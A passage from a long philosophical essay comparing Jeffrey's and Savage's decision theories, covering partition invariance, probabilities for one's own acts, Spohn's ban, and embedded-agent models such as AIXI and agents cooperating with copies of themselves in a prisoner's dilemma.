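Jeffrey's theory also doesn't need a final layer of outcomes. One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. But Broome notes that how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and that how bad a cramp would be depends on how likely she would then be to drown. In Jeffrey's formula, the value of "X and Eᵢ" is itself a desirability, which she could calculate by dividing that proposition further. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, showed that preferences among propositions that satisfy certain axioms can be represented by a probability function and a desirability function, though usually more than one pair fits. His axioms assume that every proposition can be divided further, so total value can't be a sum over single worlds. The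 derivation of Jeffrey's formula still works, because it needs only that total value and probability both add up across incompatible propositions.

### The choice of partition

The derivation assumed nothing about the propositions E₁, E₂ and so on except that they form a partition. For any other partition F₁, F₂ and so on, the sum Σ P(Fⱼ | X) · Des(X and Fⱼ) also equals T(X) / P(X). Every partition therefore gives the same desirability, a property called partition invariance.

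Suppose, for instance, that the exam paper is equally likely to be easy or hard, whatever the student does. If she studies, her chance of passing is 0.95 with an easy paper and 0.65 with a hard one. If she skips, it is 0.5 or 0.1. These figures average out to the 0.8 and 0.3 she had before. The desirability of studying when the paper is easy is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−7) = 2.5, and the other three cells work in the same way:

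| Act | Easy paper | Hard paper |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | −4 |
| Study | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Each column has probability 0.5, so studying comes to 1 and skipping to −2, exactly as before.

Savage's formula gives the same values for this table, because the difficulty of the paper doesn't depend on whether she studies. If the columns are "pass" and "fail", however, it gives skipping a value 2 higher than studying. Studying therefore comes out better in one table and skipping in the other, even though the student's beliefs and desires are the same in both. Someone who uses Savage's formula has to know which table to use, whereas Jeffrey's formula gives the right answer for both.

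The philosopher James Joyce holds that every reasonable theory of choice must have partition invariance. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000), he argues that Savage's formula is sure to be correct only for "grand world" decisions, in which the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about. Real decisions are rarely like that. The student's table stops at the exam result, but how much she values passing depends on what she expects to happen afterwards. Perhaps passing after an evening's work is worth 9 to her if next year's course suits her and −3 if it doesn't. If she thinks these equally likely, the average is 3, which is the value in her table.

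In Jeffrey's theory, studying is worth 1 whether or not she adds next year's course to her table. In Savage's theory, adding it could change the recommendation, because studying tonight might make next year's course more likely to suit her. She would then need to find new states that don't depend on studying. Binmore defended Savage by arguing that the theory is meant only for problems small enough for the agent to think through completely. Joyce argues that people also need a theory for problems they have not thought through.

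I find Joyce's argument a convincing reason to want an act's value not to depend on how finely the agent describes its results.

It does not show that a value that is the same on every partition is the right guide to action. If the exam tests only what the student learned months ago, so that studying tonight is a good sign but does not help her pass, Jeffrey's formula still gives 1 and −2 on every partition. Joyce accepts this and uses the formula as a theory of what it is rational to want rather than what it is rational to choose.

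### What the probabilities of acts affect

The table of products assumed that the student was equally likely to study or skip. If she is instead 0.9 confident that she will study, some desirabilities change and others don't:

| Proposition | Studying has probability 0.5 | Studying has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| I study | 1 | 1 |
| I skip | −2 | −2 |
| I pass | 3.55 | 3.08 |
| I fail | −5.44 | −6.44 |
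| I study or I skip | −0.5 | 0.7 |

As long as her chances of passing given each act stay the same, raising the probability of studying from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't change the acts' values. It multiplies both the total value of studying and its probability by 1.8, and the factor cancels when the first is divided by the second. Her confidence that she will study therefore makes no difference to whether she should study.

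It does affect how much she wants to pass. With the lower figure, the desirability of passing is (1.20 + 0.75) / 0.55 = 3.55. With the higher figure, it is (2.16 + 0.15) / 0.75 = 3.08, because if she passes, she is more likely to have given up an evening to study. Failing becomes less desirable for the same reason. Yet "I study or I skip", which is certain to be true, becomes more desirable, because her overall chance of passing rises from 0.55 to 0.75.

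For two incompatible propositions A and B, the general rule is

Des(A or B) = w · Des(A) + (1 − w) · Des(B), where w = P(A | A or B).

The desirability of "A or B" therefore always lies between the desirabilities of A and B. Spohn's halfway version of the theory has no such w for "I study or I skip".

In *Decision*, Jeffrey gives a grimmer example, based on the motto "death before dishonor". A man intends to kill himself if he is dishonored today. Dishonor would be worth −100 to him if he stayed alive and 0 if he died. He is about 97% sure that he would carry out his intention, so the desirability of dishonor is only −2.9. If he thought he had an even chance of losing his nerve, it would be −50. How bad dishonor seems to him thus depends heavily on what he expects to do, although dishonor is not one of his acts.

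The value of an act can also depend on the probabilities of the different ways of performing it. Suppose the student has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies with her phone off and a 0.6 chance if she leaves it on, and that these ways of studying are worth 2 and −1 respectively. "I study" is worth 1 only if she is twice as likely to turn the phone off as to leave it on. If she were twice as likely to leave it on, it would be worth 0. If she can decide about the phone now, she can avoid the issue by comparing the more specific acts directly.

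Jeffrey's framework makes it easy to divide acts in this way, since "I study with my phone off" is another proposition. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adopts the framework partly for this reason. It models agents who refine their values by dividing their options more finely, and each finer option can have a probability and a desirability.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that probabilities for one's own acts can't be sensibly interpreted. These probabilities don't affect the choice between studying and skipping, so one might wonder why a decision theory should include them.

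### Choices that come in sequence

Skyrms suggests that when an agent makes several decisions over time, the same choice can be first a consequence, then an act, and then part of the state of the world.

Imagine the student in September, deciding whether to enrol in the course. Not enrolling is worth 0. If she enrols, she will have to sit the exam, and the night before it she will either study or skip. In September, studying is a possible consequence of enrolling. If q is her probability that she will study, enrolling is worth

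q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−2) = 3q − 2,

so she should enrol only if q is more than two thirds. On the night before the exam, studying is an act, and she compares its value of 1 with −2 for skipping. The next morning, it is part of the state. If she is deciding whether to book a holiday for the week of the resits, she takes it as given that she studied and puts her chance of having to resit at 0.2. "I study the night before the exam" is the same proposition throughout, and only its probability changes.

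Savage would make her later choice part of the act, as he did with the cook who has toast in case of disaster. The options in September are then "don't enrol", "enrol and study" and "enrol and skip", and the best is "enrol and study", which is worth 1. This is good advice if she can commit in September to studying months later. If she tends to put things off, and knows it, she might enrol because of a plan she won't carry out. She could treat her future diligence as a state instead, but she would need a different model on the night before the exam, when studying is up to her.

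This seems a good reason to let agents have probabilities for what they will do later, but a weaker reason to let them have probabilities for an act they are deciding about now. The student needs q in September, when she isn't yet choosing whether to study, but not on the night she decides. Someone who objects only to probabilities for present options could accept Skyrms's point and suspend q while the student is deciding.

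### Savage's acts as propositions

Jeffrey once suggested that Savage's acts, treated as propositions, are conjunctions of material conditionals. A material conditional "if S, then O" is true whenever S is false or O is true. Breaking the egg into the bowl would then be the proposition "if the egg is good, there is a six-egg omelet, and if it is rotten, there is no omelet". Bradley reads Savage's acts similarly, but doesn't have to use material conditionals.

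Joyce objected that this cannot be correct, and Schwarz sets out the objection in *Overlapping acts*, a blog post on Joyce's 1999 book. Suppose the egg is in fact good. By making a six-egg omelet, the cook makes the whole conjunction true, since any material conditional about what happens if the egg is rotten is automatically true. But she also makes it true that "if the egg is good, there is a six-egg omelet, and if it is rotten, there is a six-egg omelet", even though she could not have made a six-egg omelet with a rotten egg. So if every proposition she can make true is one of her options, she seems to have the option of guaranteeing a six-egg omelet whatever the state of the egg.

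Schwarz replies that it is a mistake to count everything an agent can make true as an available act. The two conjunctions are different propositions even when both are true, and a theory can treat one as an option and not the other. Jeffrey sometimes wrote as if anything the agent can make true at will is an act, but Schwarz doubts that this was Jeffrey's considered view.

Schwarz thinks there is a more serious problem when two available acts have the same outcome in some state. His example, with the probability of each combination in brackets, is this:

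| Act | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | outcome 1 (0.1) | outcome 2 (0.4) |
| B | outcome 1 (0.4) | outcome 3 (0.1) |

If the agent does A, the probability of outcome 2 is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Suppose we replace A with the conjunction "if state 1, then outcome 1, and if state 2, then outcome 2". The conjunction is true in both cells of the top row, but it is also true if the agent does B in state 1, so its probability is 0.9. The probability of outcome 2 given the conjunction is then 0.4 / 0.9, or 4/9. If outcome 2 is worth 10 and outcome 1 is worth nothing, A's value falls from 8 to about 4.4 because the calculation includes a case in which the agent does B.

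The obvious solution is to use the proposition "I do A", which is true only in the top row. Conditionals about what *would* happen in each state might also work, since doing B in state 1 doesn't make it true that state 2 would have led to outcome 2. But Spohn advised decision theorists to avoid these subjunctive conditionals.

Skyrms translates Savage's theory without any conditionals. He picks two partitions from Jeffrey's algebra, one of acts and one of states that the acts don't influence. To evaluate an act A, Savage's formula weights each state K by P(K), and Jeffrey's weights it by P(K | A). Skyrms points out that an act's Jeffrey value is therefore its Savage value after conditioning on the act. Choosing the two partitions requires causal judgment, so Jeffrey's agent needs some causal concepts to make this comparison.

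If the exam tests only what the student learned months ago, "pass" and "fail" are suitable states. Suppose again that she is equally likely to study or skip, so that her overall chance of passing is 0.55. Savage's formula then gives 0.5 for skipping and −1.5 for studying. In Jeffrey's formula, conditioning on studying raises her chance of passing to 0.8 and the value of studying to 1, while conditioning on skipping lowers her chance to 0.3 and the value of skipping to −2. The two formulas now use the same propositions and probability measure but rank the acts differently.

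## The case from agents that are part of the world they model

A chess program fits Savage's picture of a decision maker well. It takes in positions and sends out moves, and its opponent learns about it only through those moves. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such an agent dualistic because it stands outside the environment it acts on. Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. For him, the game is a function that turns button presses into images, and he can choose by comparing its outputs for different inputs. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it.

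The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, works in the same way. AIXI doesn't know which environment it faces, so it considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Each program takes AIXI's actions as inputs, so AIXI assigns probabilities to what it will observe given each action, but not to the actions themselves. Fishburn's model does the same, with a separate probability measure for each act. None of the programs contains AIXI, because no program could carry out AIXI's calculations.

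Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. An embedded agent like her has no fixed channels for input and output. She is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Her choice is one more fact about the world. A large enough environment may also contain a copy of her or something that can predict her, in which case events she does not affect may be correlated with her decision.

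People are embedded agents too. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) mentions employers who predict how trustworthy their staff are and parents who predict what their children intend. It also points out that an embedded agent's act can be both a means to an end and a sign of the state of the world. For example, looking at cat pictures is a way to put off work, but it may also indicate bad air in the room.

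### Richness and austerity

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein use this picture to argue for Jeffrey's theory. They treat an agent as a physical system subject to the same laws as everything else, and place two requirements on any model of her beliefs and desires. Richness requires the model to include every proposition she can entertain, even those about her own acts and beliefs. Austerity requires it to leave out anything she is certain cannot happen.

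Savage's framework fails the richness requirement because it gives the agent no degree of belief about which act she chooses. As a result, she also can't have a degree of belief about whether other people's opinions of what she will do are correct. For example, she can have a degree of belief that her colleague expects her to cooperate, since that is a fact about the colleague, but not that the colleague is right, because that depends on what she does.

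Savage's theory fails the austerity requirement because of its rectangular field assumption, which requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. She has to rank even an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien invasion if it doesn't, although she may be certain that nothing she could do would make these events depend on the weather.

Jeffrey's framework meets the richness requirement by putting "I cooperate" in the same algebra as "it rains". The algebra can also contain propositions about the agent's future opinions, such as "tomorrow I will be 0.7 confident of rain". The framework meets the austerity requirement because it forms new propositions only with "and", "or" and "not", and none of these attaches an arbitrary outcome to a state. In Bolker's version, every proposition except the contradiction has a positive probability, so whatever the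 agent rules out is left out of the model. Desirability, which is total value divided by probability, therefore never has a zero denominator.

Only richness has much to do with being part of the world. Asking Alexei to rank a move that the game doesn't allow would be just as odd, and Aumann's complaint to Savage was about ordinary decision makers. Savage replied that such acts are like construction lines in geometry, and his reply is therefore as good or bad for Emmy as for anyone else.

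For Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, Richness requires an agent to have beliefs about her acts as well as to represent them as propositions. By contrast, Spohn's halfway version of Jeffrey's theory treats acts as propositions but gives them no probabilities, so an agent can entertain "I study tonight" without believing it to any degree. Anyone who thinks an agent can't have beliefs about her acts while deliberating will reject Richness. Richness can also conflict with the other requirement, because an agent who becomes certain that she will cooperate must drop "I defect" from her model, and can then no longer compare the two acts.

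### Beliefs without complete worlds

An agent that is part of its environment can't hold a complete description of that environment, because the agent is smaller than it. This is a problem for any theory that starts by assigning a utility to each complete possible world. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski 2020) argues that Jeffrey's framework, as Bolker axiomatised it, avoids the problem. Bolker's axioms mention only propositions and the relations between them, and they imply that there are no complete worlds, since every proposition can be divided into more specific ones. In this framework, an agent can have beliefs about tables without first having beliefs about the particles in them.

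Demski illustrates the difference with a button. Pushing it on any day is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. No program can compute this utility from a complete history of the world, because it would have to check infinitely many days to recognise a history in which nobody ever pushes the button. But an agent can easily compute her expected utility given what has happened so far. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.1 that she will never push it and 0.9 × ½ⁿ that she will push it on day n. Her expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After three days without a push, the probability that she ever will has fallen to about 0.53, and her expected utility to about 0.6. She needs only these running estimates to decide to push the button at once, which is worth 10.

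A review published with the post finds this case for Jeffrey's framework weak. The framework doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms her propositions, or how her desirabilities should change as she learns. The reviewer adds that a rival theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, handles changes in the agent's picture of the world while keeping a utility function, though it has its own drawbacks. That theory replaces ordinary expected values with a more cautious kind. The running estimates aren't always computable either. If a randomly chosen program starts on the first day and the agent pushes the button when it halts, no program can compute the probability that she ever pushes it.

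These objections seem right about how much the framework leaves out. But an embedded agent has to reason with incomplete descriptions, and a theory that applies directly to those descriptions has an advantage over one that applies to them only through complete worlds.

### Two copies of one program

Two copies of one program run on separate machines and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about its own payoff:

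| Act | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better in both columns but both copies get more if they both cooperate. Small random errors keep the copies from always agreeing. Suppose that, whichever act a copy considers, it is 90% confident that the other will do the same. Conditioning on each act then gives

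Des(cooperate) = 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

Des(defect) = 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

and it should cooperate. If the chance of a match is m, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting 5 − 4m, so cooperating comes out ahead whenever m is more than 5/7, or about 0.71.

Suppose instead that the copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever the value of p.

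Savage's formula can give either answer. With the states in the table above, it recommends defecting. But one can also describe the states by whether the copies match:

| Act | Other does the same (0.9) | Other does the opposite (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 5 |

The formula now gives 2.7 and 1.4. These states are probabilistically independent of the act, since a match is 90% likely either way. But they depend causally on it, because if the other copy is going to cooperate, this copy's choice determines whether the two match. The states in the first table are causally but not probabilistically independent of the act. The rule that states must not depend on acts therefore doesn't settle what the copy should do unless we specify which kind of dependence it forbids.

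Jeffrey's formula gives 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting with either set of states. A causal theorist can accept his algebra but choose by a different rule, so adopting the framework doesn't commit anyone to cooperating. The example doesn't settle which rule is right. Someone who favours conditioning can point out that the copies get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. The causal theorist can answer that neither copy influences the other, and that each gets more by defecting whatever the other does.

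It does show how an opinion about a copy commits an agent to an opinion about itself. If q is the program's probability that it will cooperate, its probability that the other copy will cooperate is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). A program that is 0.74 confident of the other's cooperation must therefore be 0.8 confident of its own. By Spohn's argument, a student without act probabilities had to give up her overall opinion about whether she would pass. An agent surrounded by copies and predictors would have to give up many more opinions, including how likely its copy is to cooperate. This seems the best argument for richness, though Spohn could reply that the agent needs those opinions only once it has decided.

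### Choices and observations over time

Everitt and colleagues extended evidential and causal decision theory to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. In their model, a hidden state contains facts about the agent that she can't observe, such as whether she carries a parasite. This state influences both what she does and what she later experiences. An evidential agent treats her act as evidence about the hidden state, while a causal agent leaves her probabilities for it unchanged when she considers an act and counts only the act's effects.

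Evidential decision theory can take two forms when an agent has more than one choice to make. An action-evidential agent conditions only on the act she is about to perform, while a policy-evidential agent conditions on her whole plan, including what she would do in situations that may never arise. Causal decision theory doesn't divide this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent expects the same next observation whether she considers her next act or her whole plan, because what she does later can't influence what she observes now.

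Their example is a parasite that makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. The agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it. Later she may meet a kitten, which she would enjoy petting. The three agents behave differently:

| Agent | Sees the doctor | Pets the kitten |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | yes | no |
| Policy-evidential | no | no |
| Causal | yes | yes |

Both evidential agents refuse to pet the kitten, because petting it would be a sign of the parasite. The policy-evidential agent treats her plan to refuse as evidence before any kitten appears. If half the population carries the parasite, and 80% of carriers but only 20% of other people would pet a kitten, then knowing that she wouldn't pet one lowers her probability of having the parasite from 0.5 to 0.2, and seeing the doctor no longer seems worth the fee. But her plan does nothing to remove the parasite,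 so it seems a poor reason to skip the visit.

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its agents get. By that standard, the causal agent does better in the parasite problem, and the evidential agents do better when someone has accurately predicted their choices and rewarded them accordingly. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer for embedded agents.

They also found that the causal agent's behaviour depends on a modelling choice that makes no difference to the evidential agents. Two models can agree on every probability of actions and observations but differ in what they count as part of the hidden state. In the two-copies example, if the modeller puts "which program we are both running" into the hidden state, the causal agent defects. If the modeller instead leaves the hidden state empty and treats the 90% match as the environment's response to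 the act, the causal agent cooperates. How to decide in general what belongs in the hidden state is an open question. Jeffrey's formula has a similar advantage over Savage's, since it gives the same value on every partition. But the causal theorist can say that the second model is wrong about what causes what, and that a decision theory ought to be sensitive to such mistakes.

### The embedded best response

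*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces AIXI's environments with "universes". An environment takes the agent's actions as inputs and produces observations and rewards, whereas a universe produces the whole history, including the agent's actions. The agent assigns probabilities to many universes and updates them on what it does as well as on what it sees. Its act can therefore change its beliefs about the rest of the world, as in Jeffrey's theory.

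If we average the universes by their weights, we get a single probability distribution, ρ. For any history h, it contains a prediction of the agent's next action, ρ(a | h), and a prediction of what the agent will observe after that action, ρ(e | h, a). To evaluate a policy π, the agent replaces the prediction of its own actions with π and keeps the other prediction. The probability of a whole history under the policy is then the product, over all rounds, of

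π(a | h) × ρ(e | h, a).

An embedded best response is a policy with the highest expected reward under these probabilities after any history. How strongly the agent expects to perform an act does not affect the act's value, just as the student's confidence that she would study did not affect whether she should. But ρ must give every action a nonzero probability, since otherwise ρ(e | h, a) would be undefined for some actions. Everitt and colleagues made the same assumption.

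Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for having their agent condition on its actions rather than treat them as interventions from outside, as a causal theorist would. Conditioning allows forms of cooperation that causal decision theory rules out, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason would persuade a causal theorist, because the first assumes that cooperating with a copy is a good result rather than a mistake, and the second is only about convenience. Meulemans and colleagues later argue that an intervention is artificial for an embedded agent, because nothing outside the universe makes its choice. A causal theorist could reply that imagining an intervention is only a way of isolating what an act brings about, and doesn't require anyone to be outside the world.

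Their main example shows how an agent can learn that it is playing against a copy. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent cares only about its payoff in the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other following exactly the same policy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same pool. In fact they are identical, though they don't know it, so they always make the same choice.

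With these payoffs, cooperating is better once an agent is more than 50% confident that the other is a copy. Suppose α is 0.1, and the share of policies in the pool that would have defected in every round so far is 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two, 1/8 after three and 1/16 after four. Every round in which both agents defect is evidence that they are copies, because an unrelated policy would probably have cooperated by then. The agents' confidence that they are copies rises from 0.1 to 0.18, 0.31, 0.47 and then 0.64, so they defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth on. But if α is too small compared with the share of policies that defect forever, they never start cooperating.

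A general theorem shows that if each agent in a repeated game gives some weight to the universe it actually lives in, the agents eventually come close to an equilibrium in which each follows an embedded best response to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. A second theorem shows that when all the agents share the same ρ, the result is also close to an equilibrium relative to a common standard for judging what would happen if someone deviated. Neither theorem guarantees cooperation, since mutual defection can be an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation can also be one if each agent believes "I cooperate if and only if you do." Both agents then cooperate, and because neither ever defects, neither finds out whether the belief is true.

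Much therefore depends on how likely the agents initially think copies are. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses makes copies fairly likely, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many words as describing two different ones of similar complexity. They prove that if an agent weights universes by the length of the shortest program that describes them, its beliefs about its own policy are always correlated with its beliefs about the environment, whatever the programming language. The correlation is therefore not an arbitrary addition to the model, but the proof doesn't show that it is strong enough to make any particular pair of agents cooperate.

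In more general environments, where agents also have to learn what rewards they will get, equilibrium becomes an almost empty notion. Meulemans and colleagues show that any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium under some set of beliefs. An agent might be convinced that any departure from its routine would be disastrous, and so never try one and never learn better. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that embedded agents may be especially prone to this, because they can believe not only that leaving the routine would cause a disaster, as a dualistic agent can, but also that leaving it would be a sign that they live in a bad universe.

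### Whether embedded agents need a shared algebra

An agent can cooperate with its copy without having probabilities for its own acts. Fishburn's model needs only a separate probability measure for each act. The copy cooperates with probability 0.9 under the measure for cooperating and 0.1 under the measure for defecting, which gives expected utilities of 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. The dualistic rule that Everitt and colleagues call "Savage decision theory" also gives each act its own distribution over observations, so it is closer to Fishburn's model than to Savage's. They acknowledge that both evidential and causal decision theory fit this form, given the right distributions.

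Meulemans and colleagues similarly concede that a dualistic agent would behave exactly like their embedded agent if it were certain of a single environment that responds to its actions with the probabilities ρ(e | h, a). But they argue that the two agents still differ, because the embedded agent is uncertain which universe it lives in. This difference affects behaviour if the agents explore by picking one of their hypotheses at random and acting on it for a while, since the dualistic agent has only one hypothesis to pick.

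They also describe a dualistic agent that learns to cooperate. It gives some weight to an environment in which the other player's move copies its own, and it cooperates under the same condition on α as the embedded agent. It cooperates because it falsely believes that its choice causes the other player's. A preference for simple hypotheses gives the embedded agent a reason to take copies seriously, but giving much initial weight to a mechanism that copies moves is harder to justify. This difference is a better argument for a joint model than cooperation, which both agents achieve.

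A joint model isn't enough to produce the correlation either. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's initial beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment, its embedded best response is the same as a dualistic agent's. The commuter who had a probability for taking her umbrella but treated the weather as independent of that choice is a simple example.

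Their agent is also embedded in only some of the ways that Demski and Garrabrant describe. It has beliefs about itself, and its universe can contain copies of it. But it still alternates between acting and observing through fixed channels, and no computer could carry out its calculations, so it isn't smaller than the environment a real machine inhabits. Several such agents can predict one another consistently only if they all consult the same oracle, an idealised device that answers questions no program can answer. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that they haven't explained how an agent could safely modify its own goals or way of deciding.

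Conditioning can also lose the connection between copies when the agent learns more about itself. Suppose a program thinks both machines are running the same version, which is equally likely to be one that cooperates 95% of the time or one that defects 95% of the time, with independent errors. Its probability that the other copy does the same as it does is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, close to the 90% in the example. If it then learns that both machines are running the cooperative version, its own act is no longer evidence about the other's. The other cooperates with probability 0.95 either way, so cooperating is worth 2.85 and defecting 4.8.

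The two machines are still running the same program, which might seem to matter still. Everitt and colleagues point out that an opponent running the agent's own source code defects if and only if the agent does. They call this connection logical rather than causal, and say that their models leave it out. Jeffrey's algebra doesn't supply it either, because an agent with probabilities on an algebra is assumed to know every logical consequence of what it knows. If such an agent knew its code and inputs completely, it would also know what it was going to do. Demski and Garrabrant list reasoning under uncertainty about logical facts among the open problems for embedded agents.

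Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein present Jeffrey's framework as a starting point rather than a complete theory of embedded agency. Herrmann thinks the framework needs something more to represent how an agent comes to see herself as having control over anything.

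## Can a deliberating agent assign probabilities to her own acts?

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein require a model of an agent to include her beliefs about what she will do. In 1977, Spohn proposed the opposite rule, that an adequate decision model must contain no explicit or implicit probabilities for acts, except trivial ones such as the probability of 1 that the student studies given that she studies. He expected almost everyone to find it absurd for a person to have degrees of belief about something she can do or not do as she pleases.

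The ban on assigning probabilities to one's own acts applies only to acts that the model treats as fully under the agent's control. A road closure could stop a journey across town, but a model can leave out such obstacles and treat the whole journey as an act. If the model instead includes every step of the journey, only the steps are acts, and the agent can assign a probability to arriving. Similarly, "I study tonight" is an act in the student's table, but in a more detailed model, she might decide only whether to sit down at her desk, and could then be unsure whether she will study.

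The ban also applies only to what she is deciding now. Spohn might say that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, but he took this to be a prediction about the situations he will face: there will probably be no warm days, no sudden change of fashion and no offer of 1,000 marks for wearing shorts. Once he has to decide whether to put the shorts on, the remark is out of place. Spohn's later talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, makes the restriction explicit. The student can therefore still have a probability in September for studying on the night before the exam.

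This account of predictions doesn't fit everyone. If the student tends to put things off, she may be sure that studying will be the better option that night and still doubt that she will do it. Her doubt is about herself rather than the situation. Spohn sets such weakness of will aside as a complication.

### Whether act probabilities help anyone to choose

Spohn's main argument is that act probabilities play no part in choosing. The student needs to know what studying and skipping would probably lead to, and how much she would like the results. From these she calculates a value of 1 for studying and −2 for skipping. Her probability of studying doesn't affect either value, because it cancels out even in Jeffrey's formula. Spohn thought that a decision model should contain only the beliefs and desires that show up in a person's choices and preferences, so he left act probabilities out.

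Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, objects that a person can have a belief that doesn't help her to choose. Savage's theory makes no use of her preferences about the weather, because none of her acts affects it, but she can still prefer a dry day. Elliott also knows from experience that he usually chooses a drink with caffeine, and he sees no reason why the act of choosing should take away his confidence that he will do so again.

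In his later talk, Spohn largely grants this. An agent can easily predict what she will do once she has worked out which act is best, but the prediction follows from her decision and adds nothing to it. So the student may well have an opinion about whether she will study. His ban on act probabilities is a claim about what a decision model needs, and the main reason he gives for it is parsimony.

The claim that preferences fail to reveal act probabilities is also debatable. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of "I study or I skip" is 3q − 2, where q is the student's probability of studying. If she is indifferent between this proposition and one whose desirability is −0.5, q must be 0.5. Her preferences therefore reveal the act probability, provided they cover propositions she can't choose between. Spohn meant preferences among available acts, and "I study or I skip" isn't one of those,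 because it will be true whatever she does. Elliott points out that Jeffrey's preferences are attitudes towards how desirable things are, not dispositions to choose, so they are less useful for inferring beliefs from behaviour.

### A bet on one's own act

Spohn's other argument is about betting. A common way to find out how confident someone is in a proposition is to see what odds she will accept on it. Suppose a bet pays 4 if it rains and costs L if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a probability p should accept if 4p is more than L(1 − p). If p is 0.3, she should risk up to about 1.7, so we can work out her probability from the largest loss she will risk.

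Now offer the student a bet that pays 4 if she skips and costs L if she studies, with both amounts in units of utility:

| Act | Takes the bet | Declines the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 2 | −2 |
| Study | 1 − L | 1 |

Her best option is to take the bet and skip, which is worth 2. The size of L doesn't matter, because she won't study and so won't have to pay it. She would take the bet even if L were 396, which by the usual method would show that she is at least 0.99 confident of skipping.

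If the bet pays only 2, skipping with the bet is worth 0, so she declines it and studies. She declines even if L is as low as 0.02, and the usual method now implies that her probability of skipping is below 0.01. But she can't be nearly certain both that she will skip and that she won't. Her choice depends on whether the payment is more than 3, which is how much better studying is than skipping. The bets therefore measure how strongly she prefers studying, not how likely she thinks she is to skip.

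In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) trace the problem to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by the gambles a person would accept. They compare his agent to someone facing a row of switches, each of which accepts or declines a gamble. Her settings show what she believes about the weather or the trains. But a gamble on how she will set one of the switches just adds a prize for setting it that way. So on Ramsey's definition, nothing could count as her degree of belief that she will accept a gamble she is now considering.

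Ramsey wrote that a person deliberating about an act can have a degree of belief in a result given the act without having one in the act itself, since the act is not "an intellectual problem". He allowed an exception for later acts. A person can wonder whether she will be able to keep something up, but only by thinking of her future self as somebody else.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examined both of Spohn's arguments and rejected the ban. He granted that offering someone a bet can change the probability of what she is betting on, in which case her bets no longer reveal her probabilities. But he thought this showed only that probabilities and betting rates are less closely linked than they first seem. For example, a nervous pianist might be 0.9 confident of playing a passage without a mistake, but only 0.5 confident once there is money on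 it. No bet could reveal the 0.9, though she might be right to be that confident when nobody is betting.

The pianist doesn't choose whether to make a mistake, so her case isn't quite the same as the student's, but it shows that a probability can exist when a bet can't measure it. Spohn has particular reason to accept this, because he argued that probability is a theoretical concept and needs no definition in observable terms. He used this argument to defend Fishburn's model, which is very hard to derive from preferences. If he is right, the failure of a betting test isn't enough reason to reject a probability. He could reply that a theoretical concept must at least have a use in the theory, but this is the argument from parsimony again. The betting argument seems to add little to the parsimony argument unless one agrees with Ramsey about what a degree of belief is.

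### What else the ban removes

As the exam example showed earlier, the student's overall probability of passing and her probabilities given each act together fix how likely she is to study. Spohn gives the general formula for an act H and an event A that depends on it:

P(H) = [P(A) − P(A | not H)] / [P(A | H) − P(A | not H)].

If the student is 0.55 confident of passing, for example, P(study) is (0.55 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5. To keep the ban, Spohn has to remove P(A), so the student can't have a probability of passing while she is deciding whether to study. She can say only that it would lie between 0.3 and 0.8. If A doesn't depend on H, as when A is rain, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no value for P(H), so she can keep P(A).

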